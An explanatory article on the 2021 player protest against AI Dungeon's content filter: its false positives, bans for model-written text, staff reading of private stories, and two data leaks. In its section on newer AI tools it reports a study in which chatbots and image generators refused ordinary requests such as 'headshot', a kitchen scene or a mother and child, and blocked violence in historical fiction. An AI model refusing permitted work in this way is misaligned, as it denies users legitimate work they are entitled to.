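# The 2021 player protest against AI Dungeon's content filter: false flags, privacy and human review

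## AI Dungeon, OpenAI and the filter of April 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game run by Latitude, a small company in Utah. The player writes the story together with a language model, a program that continues text with words likely to follow it. On 26 April 2021 Latitude switched on a filter against sexual content involving minors. A filter here is software that checks text against a rule and blocks or reports whatever seems to break it. Players soon protested, mostly because the filter stopped harmless stories and because Latitude's staff could read stories that players had thought were private.

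### How the game works

The player chooses a setting, such as fantasy, mystery or a zombie apocalypse, or describes a new one, and the game supplies an opening situation. The player then types what the character does or says, or narrates an event, and the model writes what happens next. The game doesn't force an ending, although ActuIA, a French news site on artificial intelligence, describes this exchange as repeating until the character dies or the player solves the mystery. Players can undo a turn they dislike, ask the model for another version, or edit the text.

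A player's story, made up of these turns, is called an adventure. The player and the model both write it, and any text the player keeps becomes part of what the model continues from. A suspicious passage in the middle of an adventure may therefore have been written by either, and readers often can't tell which from the passage alone.

An adventure stayed private unless the player published it. Before April 2021, players could share their work through a feature named Explore, which had more than 70,000 public scenarios, according to the regional magazine Utah Business. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported 18.5 million adventures for August 2020. Scenarios are starting points and adventures are played-out stories, so the two figures do not count the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that players kept most of what they wrote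 private. The 2021 filter did not distinguish between published and unpublished stories. Latitude later based its whole policy on that distinction, and under its *AI Dungeon Guidebook* (2024) nobody moderates an unpublished single-player story.

AI Dungeon had grown fast. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder and chief executive, built the first version at a hackathon in March 2019. The game was relaunched in December 2019 and drew 100,000 players in its first week. Six weeks later, according to Utah Business, it had more than a million players and six million stories. Publishers Weekly put the number of monthly active users at over one million in August 2020. TechBuzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern*, written within about a year of the launch, puts it at over two million and gives the size of the development team as twelve. Latitude raised 3.3 million dollars from investors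 in February 2021 and had about 20 employees when the dispute over the filter began two months later.

Latitude allowed adults to write sexual or otherwise explicit material, known as NSFW ("not safe for work"). A "safe mode", on by default, restricted the model to milder text, but players could switch it off. The app stores rated the game 17+. Walton told Utah Business that the company had not expected so much pornography. He explained that the maker of a traditional game starts with nothing and programs each possibility, whereas Latitude started with a model that could write almost anything and had to work out how to constrain it.

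There are two estimates of how common the explicit material was. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that a security researcher who had gained access to stored player text estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit and about half were marked NSFW. The other estimate comes from OpenAI, whose models Latitude used. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, recalled in a New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that one analysis had found more than 30 percent of players' conversations "explicitly lewd". Adler mentions only a prominent customer with a text-based role-playing game, but the description fits AI Dungeon and hardly anything else. The estimates are fairly close, although they probably counted different things. Nearly all of the material counted may have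 been adult content that Latitude permitted, so neither figure shows how much was forbidden.

### Latitude's dependence on OpenAI

The game had run on OpenAI's technology from the start. Its first version used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download, and offered the player a short list of actions to choose from. An early transcript in *2019*, a history of the game's beginnings, suggests that these options were of poor quality, since one of the four involves an attack with a slice of bread. The relaunched game let players type whatever they liked and ran on a larger version of GPT-2.

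In July 2020 Latitude moved to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. Paying subscribers got a version named Dragon, and everyone else got a weaker GPT-3 model named Griffin. The stories became much more coherent, but the change in Latitude's arrangement with OpenAI turned out to matter more. Latitude could run GPT-2 on machines of its own choosing, but it had no copy of GPT-3. It used the model through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the continuation. Every turn that used GPT-3 therefore went through OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could end the service.

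Even in the first weeks, Latitude had to guard this access for OpenAI. Walton (2020) explained in posts from August 2020 that the first reply to any custom prompt still came from GPT-2, to keep people from using the game as a back door to the API. Latitude had also fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For the GPT-2 version, those texts had included about 30 megabytes of interactive fiction from a community website.

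OpenAI required most customers to run its content filters, but Latitude was exempt. There were early signs that GPT-3 needed close supervision. In the summer of 2020, Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI text, told Publishers Weekly that the best uses would involve human editing and supervision, since some of the model's responses were "downright offensive".

That tendency came partly from the training data. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about a trillion words from the web, along with books and the English Wikipedia. In its 2023 help page *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude conceded that its own fine-tuning texts had contained unsafe material, which community members discovered, and added that OpenAI's base model contained some as well. Latitude removed the material it had found and trained a new model, but the game still produced banned content in some stories. Screen Rant (2021)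 likewise reported players' complaints that the model had introduced forbidden content into innocent scenes without any prompting. Some players did ask for such content. Neither company has quantified how much of it came from them and how much from the model.

### Two accounts of how the crisis began

OpenAI says it found the problem. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, drawing on Tom Simonite's reporting for Wired, reports that a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories involving children, and that OpenAI asked Latitude to take immediate action. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one." Adler similarly writes that he "discovered a crisis" in the spring of 2021, and that sometimes the users and sometimes the AI had started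 the offending scenes.

Latitude gives a different account on its help page. It wrote that it became aware in early 2021 of players publishing such stories, and that it started the conversation with OpenAI itself. OpenAI then decided to change its content policy to forbid the material, and Latitude says it agreed with the decision.

The two versions can mostly be reconciled, because each company could have found its own evidence at about the same time. Latitude refers to published stories, which anyone browsing Explore could find, while OpenAI monitored what players sent to the model, which would have included private play. The remaining disagreement would then be about which company alerted the other. On that point, the press mostly follows OpenAI's version. Utah Business reports that Latitude acted after OpenAI shared its concerns, and TechSpot (2021) reports that OpenAI asked for immediate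 action. But both quote Altman's statement to Wired and may well rely on the same report, so they add little independent evidence. Latitude gave its version two years later, in an apology to its customers, and had some reason to present itself as the company that raised the alarm.

In February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that Latitude was working on the excess of pornography but did not yet have the answers. Walton said the aim was less to "clamp down on things" than to let users avoid what they did not want to see, and that the company had no intention of policing players' stories. About ten weeks later, it was policing them. The decision to filter, whoever first made it, seems to have come late and quickly.

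Latitude describes the decision as a choice between two bad options. It could build its own filter in a very short time, or it could adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex between adults and also fantasy violence, which is central to a dungeon game. OpenAI might also have cut the game off: "The risk of getting shut down was real." Latitude chose to build its own filter, and later judged the result rushed and "poorly executed".

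Only Latitude has described the choice in these terms, and its account conveniently spreads the blame, but it is plausible. OpenAI was then Latitude's exclusive provider of language models, so a company of 20 people had no replacement of similar quality at hand. Adler's essay also supports the claim that OpenAI wanted a stricter rule than the one Latitude adopted. He writes that after months of debate OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models altogether, because users were intensely attached to chatbots and there was a lack of tools to manage this safely, a reason unrelated to minors. Latitude was therefore trying to allow adult content while banning sexual content involving minors, on the system of a supplier that was moving towards a stricter policy.

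### 26 to 28 April 2021

Latitude started the filter as a test on Monday 26 April without announcing it. Players found out when some of those writing NSFW stories got the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" instead of the next turn, with no reason given. Utah Business notes that unannounced changes were normal for Latitude because the game was always in flux. This one prompted speculation about censorship and privacy the same day. By comparing cases, players worked out that the error came up in stories with minors and in stories with bestiality, although the rule Latitude published a day later did not mention bestiality.

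Descriptions of the filter differ. Techdirt calls it a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases, and reports that Latitude meant it to block both players' input and the model's replies. Latitude itself spoke of "an automated system that detects inappropriate content" and of text "flagged by the model", which sounds more like a trained classifier, though the company later called it "a simple filter solution". A flag marks text as a suspected breach of the rules, and a flag on text that breaks no rule is a false positive. Players were already collecting examples of false positives, the best known of which involved an eight-year-old laptop.

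Latitude explained the filter in a blog post on Tuesday 27 April. The post began, as quoted by ActuIA, "Yesterday, we released a test system", which dates the filter to 26 April, not the 27th, as at least one account has it. Latitude admitted that it had not told the community in advance and that this had surprised users, including the volunteers and others who moderated the game's forums.

The post defined the test's main target as "content that is sexual or suggestive involving minors", wording that Utah Business reprinted. The full rule also covered child sexual exploitation, and fantasy content that sexualises minors or characters who appear to be minors. Latitude declared "zero tolerance" for all of it. Any automatic check would have difficulty with two of the terms, because whether a passage is "suggestive" or a character "appears" to be a minor depends on the surrounding story. Even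 a person reading the whole text might hesitate over either.

Latitude promised to "continue to support other NSFW content, including consensual adult content, violence, and profanity", as quoted by TechSpot. It also appealed to its founding principles, including the promotion of "freedom of thought and expression", as quoted by Screen Rant. Some players doubted that the restrictions would stay this narrow. On the 26th, before Latitude's post appeared, one wrote on Discord, the chat service where much of the community met, that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that enforcement of this kind tends to expand.

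In the post, Latitude presented the filter as enforcement of its own policies. In the 2023 help page, it explained the same measures as compliance with OpenAI's policies. Both can be true, since Latitude agreed with the rule, but a player who read only the post would hardly have known how little choice the company had.

Another sentence in the post drew more attention than the rule. Latitude wrote that it "reviews content flagged by the model" to improve the system, enforce its policies and comply with the law. In this human review, a person read the flagged text and sometimes, as Latitude later explained on Discord, the same player's other stories. On 28 April a player asked the company on Twitter whether this meant it was reading unshared private stories.

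## Harmless stories that the filter flagged

Players had no list of what the filter looked for, so they posted the sentences it had stopped. In the best-known example, players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). TechSpot gives the full input as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", and Utah Business and Futurism also mention the laptop. Futurism credits Wired for the example, and TechSpot and Utah Business quote the same Wired article elsewhere in their reports, so all four accounts may go back to one player's complaint.

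The two best-supported examples are ones that Latitude accepted as mistakes. A Reddit user named Kagamirin02 posted a screenshot from a story about a ballerina who had twisted an ankle, which the filter flagged right after the player typed a swear word. The same player told Vice about a story whose main character was a mother. The game stopped the model from mentioning her children at all, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Walton told Vice that these flags were errors, and that Latitude was improving the system and working on a way for players to report false positives.

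TechSpot describes one more screenshot, in which the filter had objected to the question "Did you find that stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy?"

No obvious simple rule explains all four flags. The laptop sentence contains a low number but no child. The mother's story and the question about the boy involve children but nothing sexual. The ballerina's story, as Vice describes it, has neither a child nor a number, only a swear word that also has a sexual meaning. The filter may have combined several signs or checked more of the story than the last sentence.

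### Why matching words goes wrong

To see the difficulty, suppose an online wine shop forbids customers to order alcohol for anyone under 18. Its software stops any order whose note contains both the name of a drink and a number below 18 followed by "year-old". A customer writes, "A 12-year-old whisky for my father's birthday." The software stops this lawful order because it checks only that both items occur, not whether the number describes a person or the whisky.

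The shop could add an exception for "12-year-old whisky", but it would then need one for ten-year-old port and everything else people describe by age. A broader exception for any note with the number near the word "whisky" would also let through "whisky for my 12-year-old". The two notes share nearly all their words, and only the grammar distinguishes them. A request for cider for a son who has just started primary school already passes, because it contains no number. The shop's rule is about who will drink the alcohol, and the words are only a rough sign of that.

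The laptop sentence fits this pattern if Latitude's filter treated a low number before "year-old" as a sign of a minor. The filter could also have matched "turn on" as a sexual phrase. This is a guess, since neither a list of the filter's terms nor a measurement of its error rate seems to have been published.

There is some evidence that the filter matched words. Techdirt calls it a blocklist and writes of "keyword searches" of players' private content. TechSpot reports that the game no longer allowed certain words and phrases, and Futurism reports that Latitude barred the model from accepting or using certain terms. None of them cites a document or a person at Latitude for this. But Latitude had filtered by words before. According to Wired, the game's optional safe mode removed suggestions that contained certain words, and in 2020 players noticed an experimental filter that replaced a word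 for sexual assault with "respect". Latitude dropped that feature. A company in a hurry would probably have used the same method again, although it could also have hastily trained a classifier, which learns from labelled examples instead of looking words up.

### What a small error rate does

Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong about most of the text it flags when the content it looks for is rare. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of how AI Dungeon's filter performed.

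Suppose players write 100,000 stories, of which 200 break the rule. Suppose also that the filter catches 90 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,800. It then makes 180 correct flags and 998 false ones. Only about 15 percent of its flags are correct, even though it passes 99 percent of harmless stories, because harmless stories outnumber the others by about 500 to one.

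The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the banned material is. If 2,000 of the 100,000 stories broke the rule, the same filter would make 1,800 correct flags and 980 wrong ones, so about 65 percent would be correct. Nobody has published the true proportion of rule-breaking stories in AI Dungeon. Walton told Vice that stories broke the terms of service in "very few cases", which would put the game closer to the first example than to this one.

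That calculation assumes the filter checks each story only once. In practice the filter ran during play, so a long adventure had many chances to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless inputs, and that each error is independent. A harmless story of 21 inputs then has about a 19 percent chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.99^21). At 69 inputs the chance reaches 50 percent.

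If the first illustration used that 19 percent instead of 1 percent, the number of flagged harmless stories would rise from 998 to about 19,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged stories would then have broken the rule. A developer who tests single sentences and finds one error in a hundred could easily think the filter is nearly ready.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. A story about a mother mentions her children repeatedly, so a filter that flags one mention will probably flag the others, while a story about a dragon who opens a bakery may never trigger it. If the average error rate is the same, this clustering means that fewer players encounter false positives, but those who do may be unable to continue their story. Kagamirin02 described roughly this situation.

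Screen Rant was less critical of the filter than most players were. It wrote that the system seemed to work "for the most part" and that false flags "seem to be the exception". It mentioned recent tests of the game but not who ran them or how many inputs they covered. False flags may still be rare as a share of inputs, since a 1 percent error rate would let nearly every harmless input through. But Wired reported that, according to OpenAI's website, the game had more than 20,000 players a day. If 20,000 people each played one harmless story of 21 inputs a day, a 1 percent error rate would give about 3,800 of them at least one false flag daily.

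Vice found a great many examples of false flags on the game's Reddit forum, many of them with no sexual content at all. These posts cannot establish how common the errors were, because players post the absurd flags and not the thousands of turns that went normally. Latitude's own account is stronger evidence, since the company had been able to see the flags and had little reason to exaggerate how badly its filter had worked. In 2023 it wrote that even players who understood the content policy had trouble creating stories "because of all the false positives".

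### Banned content that passed

The filter also missed text that, in Vice's judgement, it should have flagged, and some players shared screenshots of it. In a tweet on 1 May 2021, which TechSpot reproduced, a player complained that the filter was broken and that the model was still producing the banned material. According to Screen Rant, some players still encountered such material without prompting it after the filter was on.

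With most filters, the operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A shorter list of terms, for example, flags fewer harmless stories about laptops but lets more banned text through. This filter stopped a mother's goodbye and also missed plain breaches of the rule, because the signs it relied on did not separate harmless text from banned text well. Making it stricter or looser would not have fixed that. Vice compared the result to the blogging site Tumblr, whose automatic check for pornography often flagged pictures of the cartoon cat Garfield.

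Futurism argued that the filter's extra caution seemed "more than justifiable", given what Latitude had found on its service. That position is reasonable if a missed breach is much worse than an interrupted story, and if a false positive only interrupts the story. But in AI Dungeon, a flag could also lead to human review of the story, and some players lost their accounts.

### Bans for text that the model wrote

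Before the filter existed, Latitude's staff banned players when they learned that someone had used the game to generate the forbidden material, according to Wired. The first version of the filter could ban players automatically. Latitude later admitted that some players "were erroneously banned, and they shouldn't have been" because of this "algorithmic banning". It did not say how many, or how many flags led to a ban. If every flag in the first illustration above had led to a ban, 998 of the 1,178 banned accounts would have belonged to people whose stories broke no rule.

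Some players were banned unjustly because the filter correctly flagged text that the model, not the player, had written. Unsafe data in Latitude's fine-tuning texts and in OpenAI's base model could lead the model to produce prohibited content in an ordinary scene, and a filter that examines only the words cannot distinguish the model's text from the player's. Latitude acknowledged that unsafe output had in some instances led to players "getting banned from the platform for content they didn't write".

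According to Screen Rant, some players thought in 2021 that the inappropriate stories might come from the human-written narratives on which the developers had trained the game, not from what other players had typed. Latitude's admission two years later largely supports this view.

Latitude was therefore punishing some customers for a fault in its own product. Other players did ask for the banned content, and Latitude needed some way to enforce its rule against them. But banning a player means judging what that person did, and a flag on text that the player and the model wrote together is only part of the evidence. To judge fairly, Latitude would have needed at least a record of whether the player or the model wrote each turn, and a person or program to review how the scene had developed.

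### The reported change to a classifier in July 2021

According to *YMMV / AI Dungeon 2*, a page on the fan-edited wiki TV Tropes, Latitude changed the filter to a classifier at the end of July 2021. False positives then increased, according to the page, and players could no longer find out which words had caused a flag. No statement by Latitude or news report seems to confirm the change.

Players who noticed a difference in late July may have been seeing the change from Latitude's own filter to OpenAI's. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired in May that Latitude must now use OpenAI's filtering technology. In mid-August Latitude announced a new arrangement meant to reduce wrong flags, and its post, as quoted by Techdirt, refers to what happens when a player's input "triggers OpenAI's filter". So an OpenAI filter was apparently in use by then, even though Latitude had built its own in April to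 avoid OpenAI's. Neither Wired nor Techdirt explains how OpenAI's filter worked or says when the change happened.

A classifier could, in principle, have avoided flagging the laptop. With enough labelled examples, it can learn that a machine's age is irrelevant without anyone writing an exception. But its decisions come from many small statistical weights, so its mistakes are harder to explain to the person affected. When a word list blocks a player, they can at least guess which word caused it.

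### Blocked fiction in newer AI tools

Writers have made similar complaints about much more capable systems. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago examined how consumer tools that generate text and images moderate what people make. They first read the policies of 14 tools. Seven mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review. Only five clearly described how users could appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals concerned restricted accounts rather than blocked text.

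In October 2024, the researchers then searched seven Reddit forums for 16 keywords such as "censor", "flag" and "refuse". The forums covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot's image generator, Gemini, Midjourney and Perplexity. The search returned 5,185 posts. The researchers discarded the irrelevant ones by hand, kept 1,123, and drew a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. At least two researchers coded each post and comment.

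Users of all six tools described the tool blocking plainly malicious requests, so the moderation did work against its main targets. Users of five of the six also reported false positives. One could not get a kitchen scene from Midjourney because "cutting board" contains "cutting". Another found that ChatGPT's image generator refused "headshot", the ordinary term for a portrait photograph. Gemini refused a user's request for a picture of a mother and child, but produced the picture once the user removed the child from the request. Kagamirin02 had run into a very similar problem in AI Dungeon three years earlier.

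The more important finding for fiction was that users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored the task. In the University of Chicago's summary of the study, fiction writers objected to blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories. One ChatGPT user pointed out that a story set in medieval times will probably contain fighting. These cases differ somewhat from the laptop error because the filter may have recognised violence correctly. The dispute is over whether a rule against violent content should apply to a battle in a novel.

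Some complaints had nothing to do with filters. A ChatGPT user wrote that whenever anything bad happened to the hero of a fight scene, the hero recovered at once and became a role model to everyone. Gao and colleagues attributed this mainly to developers training models to give widely acceptable answers. A writer who gets a bland story may not be able to tell whether a filter or the model's training caused it. Users of five of the six tools also complained that explanations for blocked requests were unclear.

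The study can't show how often any of this happens, because people tend to post when something has gone wrong and the keywords selected for those posts. The posts were also spread very unevenly across forums, with 38 of the 130 sampled posts coming from the ChatGPT forum and one from Perplexity's. The researchers also left out the tools most like AI Dungeon. They excluded Character.AI because it is designed for role-play, and the forum of the story-writing service NovelAI because they found almost no moderation there. The sample does show that the same types of error occur across several companies' products, including products with far better language models than Latitude had in 2021.

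It also reports that the errors discouraged some users. A former user of ChatGPT's image generator described thinking of something to try, then giving up on the idea for fear of "triggering arbitrary warnings". Gao and colleagues recommend that when a flag is likely to be wrong, a tool should issue a warning, mask the result or offer a changed version instead of refusing outright.

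## Who could read private stories, and two leaks

Latitude's employees could read a flagged story even if the player had never shared it with anyone.

### How a flag led to a reader

Latitude's blog post had not explained how the review worked, but the company did so on Discord, Vice reported. After the filter flagged a passage, a staff member read the player's inputs. The staff member stopped reading if the flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, they "may look at the user's other stories" for signs that the player was using the game for banned purposes.

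ActuIA understood the blog post to mean that staff saw only flagged text. The Discord statement contradicts this, since staff could read everything else a player had written if a single flag seemed correct.

Latitude's stated purposes required staff to read different things. To improve the filter, they had to read text it had flagged by mistake as well as text it had flagged correctly, so that developers could fix the mistakes. Reading a player's other stories makes more sense for enforcing policy or complying with the law, because it helps show whether a breach was a one-off.

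Walton told Vice that human moderators looked only at the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service. That can't be quite right, because someone has to read a flagged story to find out whether it breaks them. Walton also said a Latitude developer reviewed such cases partly "to ensure that our automated systems are accurate". The number of stories staff had to read therefore depended on how many the filter flagged, not on how many broke the terms.

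The number may still have been small, because Latitude had only about 20 employees. If the filter had wrongly stopped 3,800 players a day, as in the earlier illustration, and each case took one minute to check, checking them all would have taken 63 hours a day, a full working day for eight people. Either the filter produced far fewer flags or staff left most of them unread. Latitude doesn't seem to have published a count.

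In 2023, Latitude gave a reason that the blog post had not: "To remain compliant with OpenAI, we were required to manually moderate player stories." It also admitted that it had failed to tell players clearly what was happening and why. The requirement shifts some of the responsibility to OpenAI, but how much is unclear, because Latitude did not say whether OpenAI required staff to read every flagged story, or whether it required them to go through a player's other stories.

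### Why false flags made the review more intrusive

A reviewer has to read private text to dismiss a mistaken flag. In the earlier illustration of 100,000 stories, staff who checked every flag would read between five and six harmless stories for every real breach. Even if the reviewer closes a harmless story after a few lines, the player has lost some privacy.

The harmless stories that reach a reviewer are probably disproportionately erotic fiction about adults, because a filter that looks for sexual language will stop those stories more often than ones without it. Its mistakes would then mostly affect the stories that players least wanted anyone to see, even though Latitude allowed them.

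Even a correct flag could expose a player who had done nothing wrong, because the model might have written the flagged text. After confirming the flag, a reviewer could read the player's other stories.

Several players described what they stood to lose. One, who uses the name Mimi and claims to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that it had let them "explore aspects of my psyche that I never realized existed". Mimi's writing included poetry and parodies of The Twilight Zone as well as erotica. A married man told Vice that he used the game to explore sexual fantasies his wife did not share, as an alternative to being unfaithful. He objected that a "broken algorithm" did not justify invading his privacy, let alone reading further.

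CabbieCat, another player who spoke to Vice, had used AI Dungeon to deal with having been sexually abused as a child. It helped that the player could pause or edit a scene at any time. To CabbieCat, the new policy felt like learning that "there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along". A filter looking for sexual content and minors could easily flag a survivor's account of abuse, and a reviewer who didn't know the player would then have to judge why it was written.

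Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Ethics of AI in Games* that players often don't know what data games collect about them, and that many are relaxed about play they believe to be anonymous. AI Dungeon's players must have known that the game stored their stories, since they could return to them, but they knew much less about who else could read them. Utah Business found players asking how Latitude stored their stories and shared them within the company, and three weeks after the filter started they still had no answer.

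### The security flaw of April 2021

On 28 April, two days after the filter started, players learned that an outsider had already downloaded private stories in bulk. A security researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps had published a report on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a blog reposted it as *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021). The researcher, an engineer who had helped write the game's Discord bot, had found a flaw that let anyone who knew of it read unpublished adventures, scenarios and posts.

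The researcher AetherDevSecOps found the flaw on 18 April, collected data for a few hours that night and told Latitude on the 19th. Latitude fixed the flaw before the report came out. According to the researcher, Latitude had fixed exactly the same flaw after an earlier warning, but it had come back. The researcher concluded that a private warning was not enough and published the report "as leverage", so that players would put pressure on the company too.

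Every adventure since 16 December 2019 was at risk, and the game held about 50 million of them. The researcher took all 343,000 adventures that players had created from the start of 15 April to the start of 19 April, which contained 12 million turns. This was far more than was needed to prove that the flaw existed, and the data included usernames, as Gizmodo Australia (2021) reported. AetherDevSecOps says that the analysis used anonymised text and that all the private data was deleted afterwards. Latitude repeated that claim but could not confirm it.

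The researcher published counts of short phrases, leaving out any that appeared in fewer than ten adventures to avoid identifying anyone. Players had typed "you summon a demon" in 129 adventures, for example. Before counting, the researcher removed multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening prompts and everything the model had written, and kept at most five adventures per player. This left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million player inputs, about 21 per adventure.

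The researcher then used two word lists to calculate the figures that the press repeated. An adventure counted as explicit if the player had typed any word that has only a lewd meaning. It counted as NSFW if it contained such a word or one that can be either lewd or innocent. The researcher classed 31.4 percent of the adventures as explicit and 46.3 percent as NSFW. The NSFW label came from these lists, though Vice's statement that about half of the stories "are marked as NSFW" could suggest that players had applied it.

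These figures depend on the same kind of word matching that players mocked in Latitude's filter. A single word in some 21 inputs was enough to classify a whole adventure. AetherDevSecOps called the percentages lower bounds because the lists were incomplete, which is fair for missing words but ignores innocent uses of listed ones. About 28,000 of the 87,000 NSFW adventures, nearly a third, qualified only through words that also have an innocent use, so the 31.4 percent figure is more reliable. If "naked" was one of those words, a torch with a naked flame would have counted.

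The sample also covered only four days, from a Thursday to a Sunday, and people may play differently at weekends. The researcher counted only what players typed, so the figures leave out stories in which only the model wrote explicit text. According to Utah Business, most of the pornographic text came from the model. The share of adventures containing any explicit text could therefore have been higher than the figures show.

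The researcher overstated the findings by writing that "almost half of the userbase" was involved with NSFW stories. The percentages count stories, not players. The share of players could be much lower if a few of them wrote most of the NSFW stories, or much higher if many players each wrote only a few. The figures do support the conclusion that a leak of AI Dungeon's stories would expose a great deal of sexual writing. AetherDevSecOps compared such a leak to a break-in at an adult website, with the same risk of blackmail.

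The report also criticised the new human review as a breach of trust. The researcher admitted that this criticism was ironic in a report about a data breach, but claimed to have treated players' data with more respect than the developers had.

Latitude told players about the breach nearly six months later. In a notice reported by Gizmodo Australia, the company said it had needed the time to review the data extensively and had brought in outside specialists. It confirmed that the researcher had obtained unpublished content with usernames, but no passwords or email addresses. Latitude promised to email the affected players within a day and listed its repairs, including wider automated testing and a security audit. Players who followed the game closely had known about the flaw since April, but no player could tell whether their own stories had been copied until the emails went out.

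In a later help page, *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude admits that it "took too long to disclose the incident" and says that the researcher published the details as a result. That doesn't fit the dates well, since the report came out nine days after Latitude had heard of the flaw. The researcher also gave a different reason for publishing, which was that the flaw had returned. Latitude says that the researcher accessed its systems from 15 to 19 April. According to the researcher, players created the stories on those dates, and the access began on the 18th.

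Latitude believes nobody else used the flaw. Its basis for this is unclear, since AetherDevSecOps had found that the company had no alarm for unusual traffic, and the flaw had been open at least once before.

### The excerpts on 4chan

The other leak began with people whose job was to read AI Dungeon stories. On 27 May 2021, a month after the filter started, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from the stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The fullest account is Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, a help page the company wrote more than a year later.

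Latitude traced the excerpts to a company named Taskup, which Latitude had never used. It asked OpenAI, which investigated and found that its data-labelling vendor had been using Taskup. Data labellers read samples of text and record which category each belongs to. One Taskup contractor, who had been labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving minors, had posted parts of the stories. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

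The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published the information. Latitude asked players only for an email address, but it thought a player might have typed real names and places into an adventure, where the contractor could have seen them.

According to Latitude, OpenAI had shared the AI Dungeon text "without our knowledge or permission". Latitude knew that OpenAI received the text, but says it did not know that OpenAI passed some of it on. A private story could therefore go from Latitude to OpenAI, then to the vendor, to Taskup and finally to one contractor. A player who had read Latitude's blog post and its explanation on Discord would have known only about the readers at Latitude.

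OpenAI does not seem to have published an account of the leak, so all of this rests on Latitude, which had an interest in showing that the fault lay elsewhere. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), by Markov, Zhang and colleagues, does describe how OpenAI built a later filter. OpenAI drew a large random sample of the text passing through its service, masked any personal information in it, and scored it with its latest classifier. It then selected some texts at random, some that the classifier scored as likely breaches, and some about which the classifier was least certain. External annotators labelled the selection, and OpenAI's auditors checked part of their work. One of the categories was sexual content involving minors. Steven Adler, who dealt with the AI Dungeon case at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

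The paper also shows that this work takes so much reading because some banned content is very rare. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.017 percent contained hateful content with threats, so annotators would have to read nearly 600,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 examples. Using the classifier to choose texts yielded up to 22 times as many undesired examples, but even at best, annotators would still have to read about 27,000 prompts. Choosing texts this way also deliberately steers human readers towards the most sensitive ones.

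Markov and colleagues described the system as it stood in 2022, and OpenAI may not have masked personal information in the same way when the contractor saw the AI Dungeon stories. Masking would be difficult in fiction anyway. Software can recognise an email address by its form, but the name of a player's real neighbour looks like a character's.

Latitude again told its players late. Its lawyers had advised it to say nothing publicly until it had reported the leak to the authorities in every jurisdiction under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Latitude now calls that delay unnecessary and a mistake, and no longer works with those lawyers. OpenAI also had to approve all of Latitude's communications at the time, and took longer to do so than Latitude would have liked. Latitude says it told players immediately when someone accessed its storage servers in August 2022.

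The two leaks had different causes, although Latitude notes that people often treat them as one. One came from a flaw in how Latitude protected stored stories, which would have exposed them even if the company had never built a filter. The excerpts reached 4chan because OpenAI was having people read stories to improve the detection of banned content. As far as anyone has shown, Latitude's own reviewers caused neither leak, so ending their work sooner would not have prevented them. The 4chan leak was much smaller than the 343,000 adventures that AetherDevSecOps downloaded, but it was closer to what the protesters feared because the contractor put players' actual writing on a public message board. AetherDevSecOps published only phrase counts and percentages.

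Improving a filter requires this kind of human review, at least for a time, so a company that wants fewer false flags has a reason to show more private text to more people. Latitude has since demanded stronger data protection from its suppliers. Its staff now read players' inputs only with permission, according to the company's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*

### Human review at chatbot companies

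The large chatbot companies still let people read some private conversations. Anonyome's *Claude privacy* quoted a company statement in 2025 that "By default, Anthropic employees cannot access your conversations with Claude," but the exceptions include a safety review of flagged content. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted in 2026 by ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, also lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even when the user has opted out of training. For users who do allow training, Anthropic promises in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* to separate the text from the user's ID before anyone reviews it, and to let only a small number of staff see it. OpenAI's 2026 help page on consumer data permits a limited number of employees and outside service providers to read content when they need to, for instance to investigate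 abuse. OpenAI may also send selected portions to outside providers for "data annotation and safety purposes", under a duty of confidentiality. The Taskup contractor's work in 2021 would fit that description.

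## The protest, the argument over private fiction, and Latitude's reversal

The players' protest was loud, but its effect on Latitude's business is hard to measure.

### What players did

Utah Business describes furious reactions on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and a Reddit forum full of memes mocking Latitude and the game. Wired reported much the same, and TechSpot reproduced some of the posts. There is little doubt that players were angry, but nobody seems to have counted the posts or the people who wrote them.

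One Discord server closed temporarily because its moderators could not keep up with the discussion and needed to sleep. Utah Business calls it the unofficial AI Dungeon server, so the closure looks like a decision by volunteers rather than an attempt by Latitude to stop the criticism.

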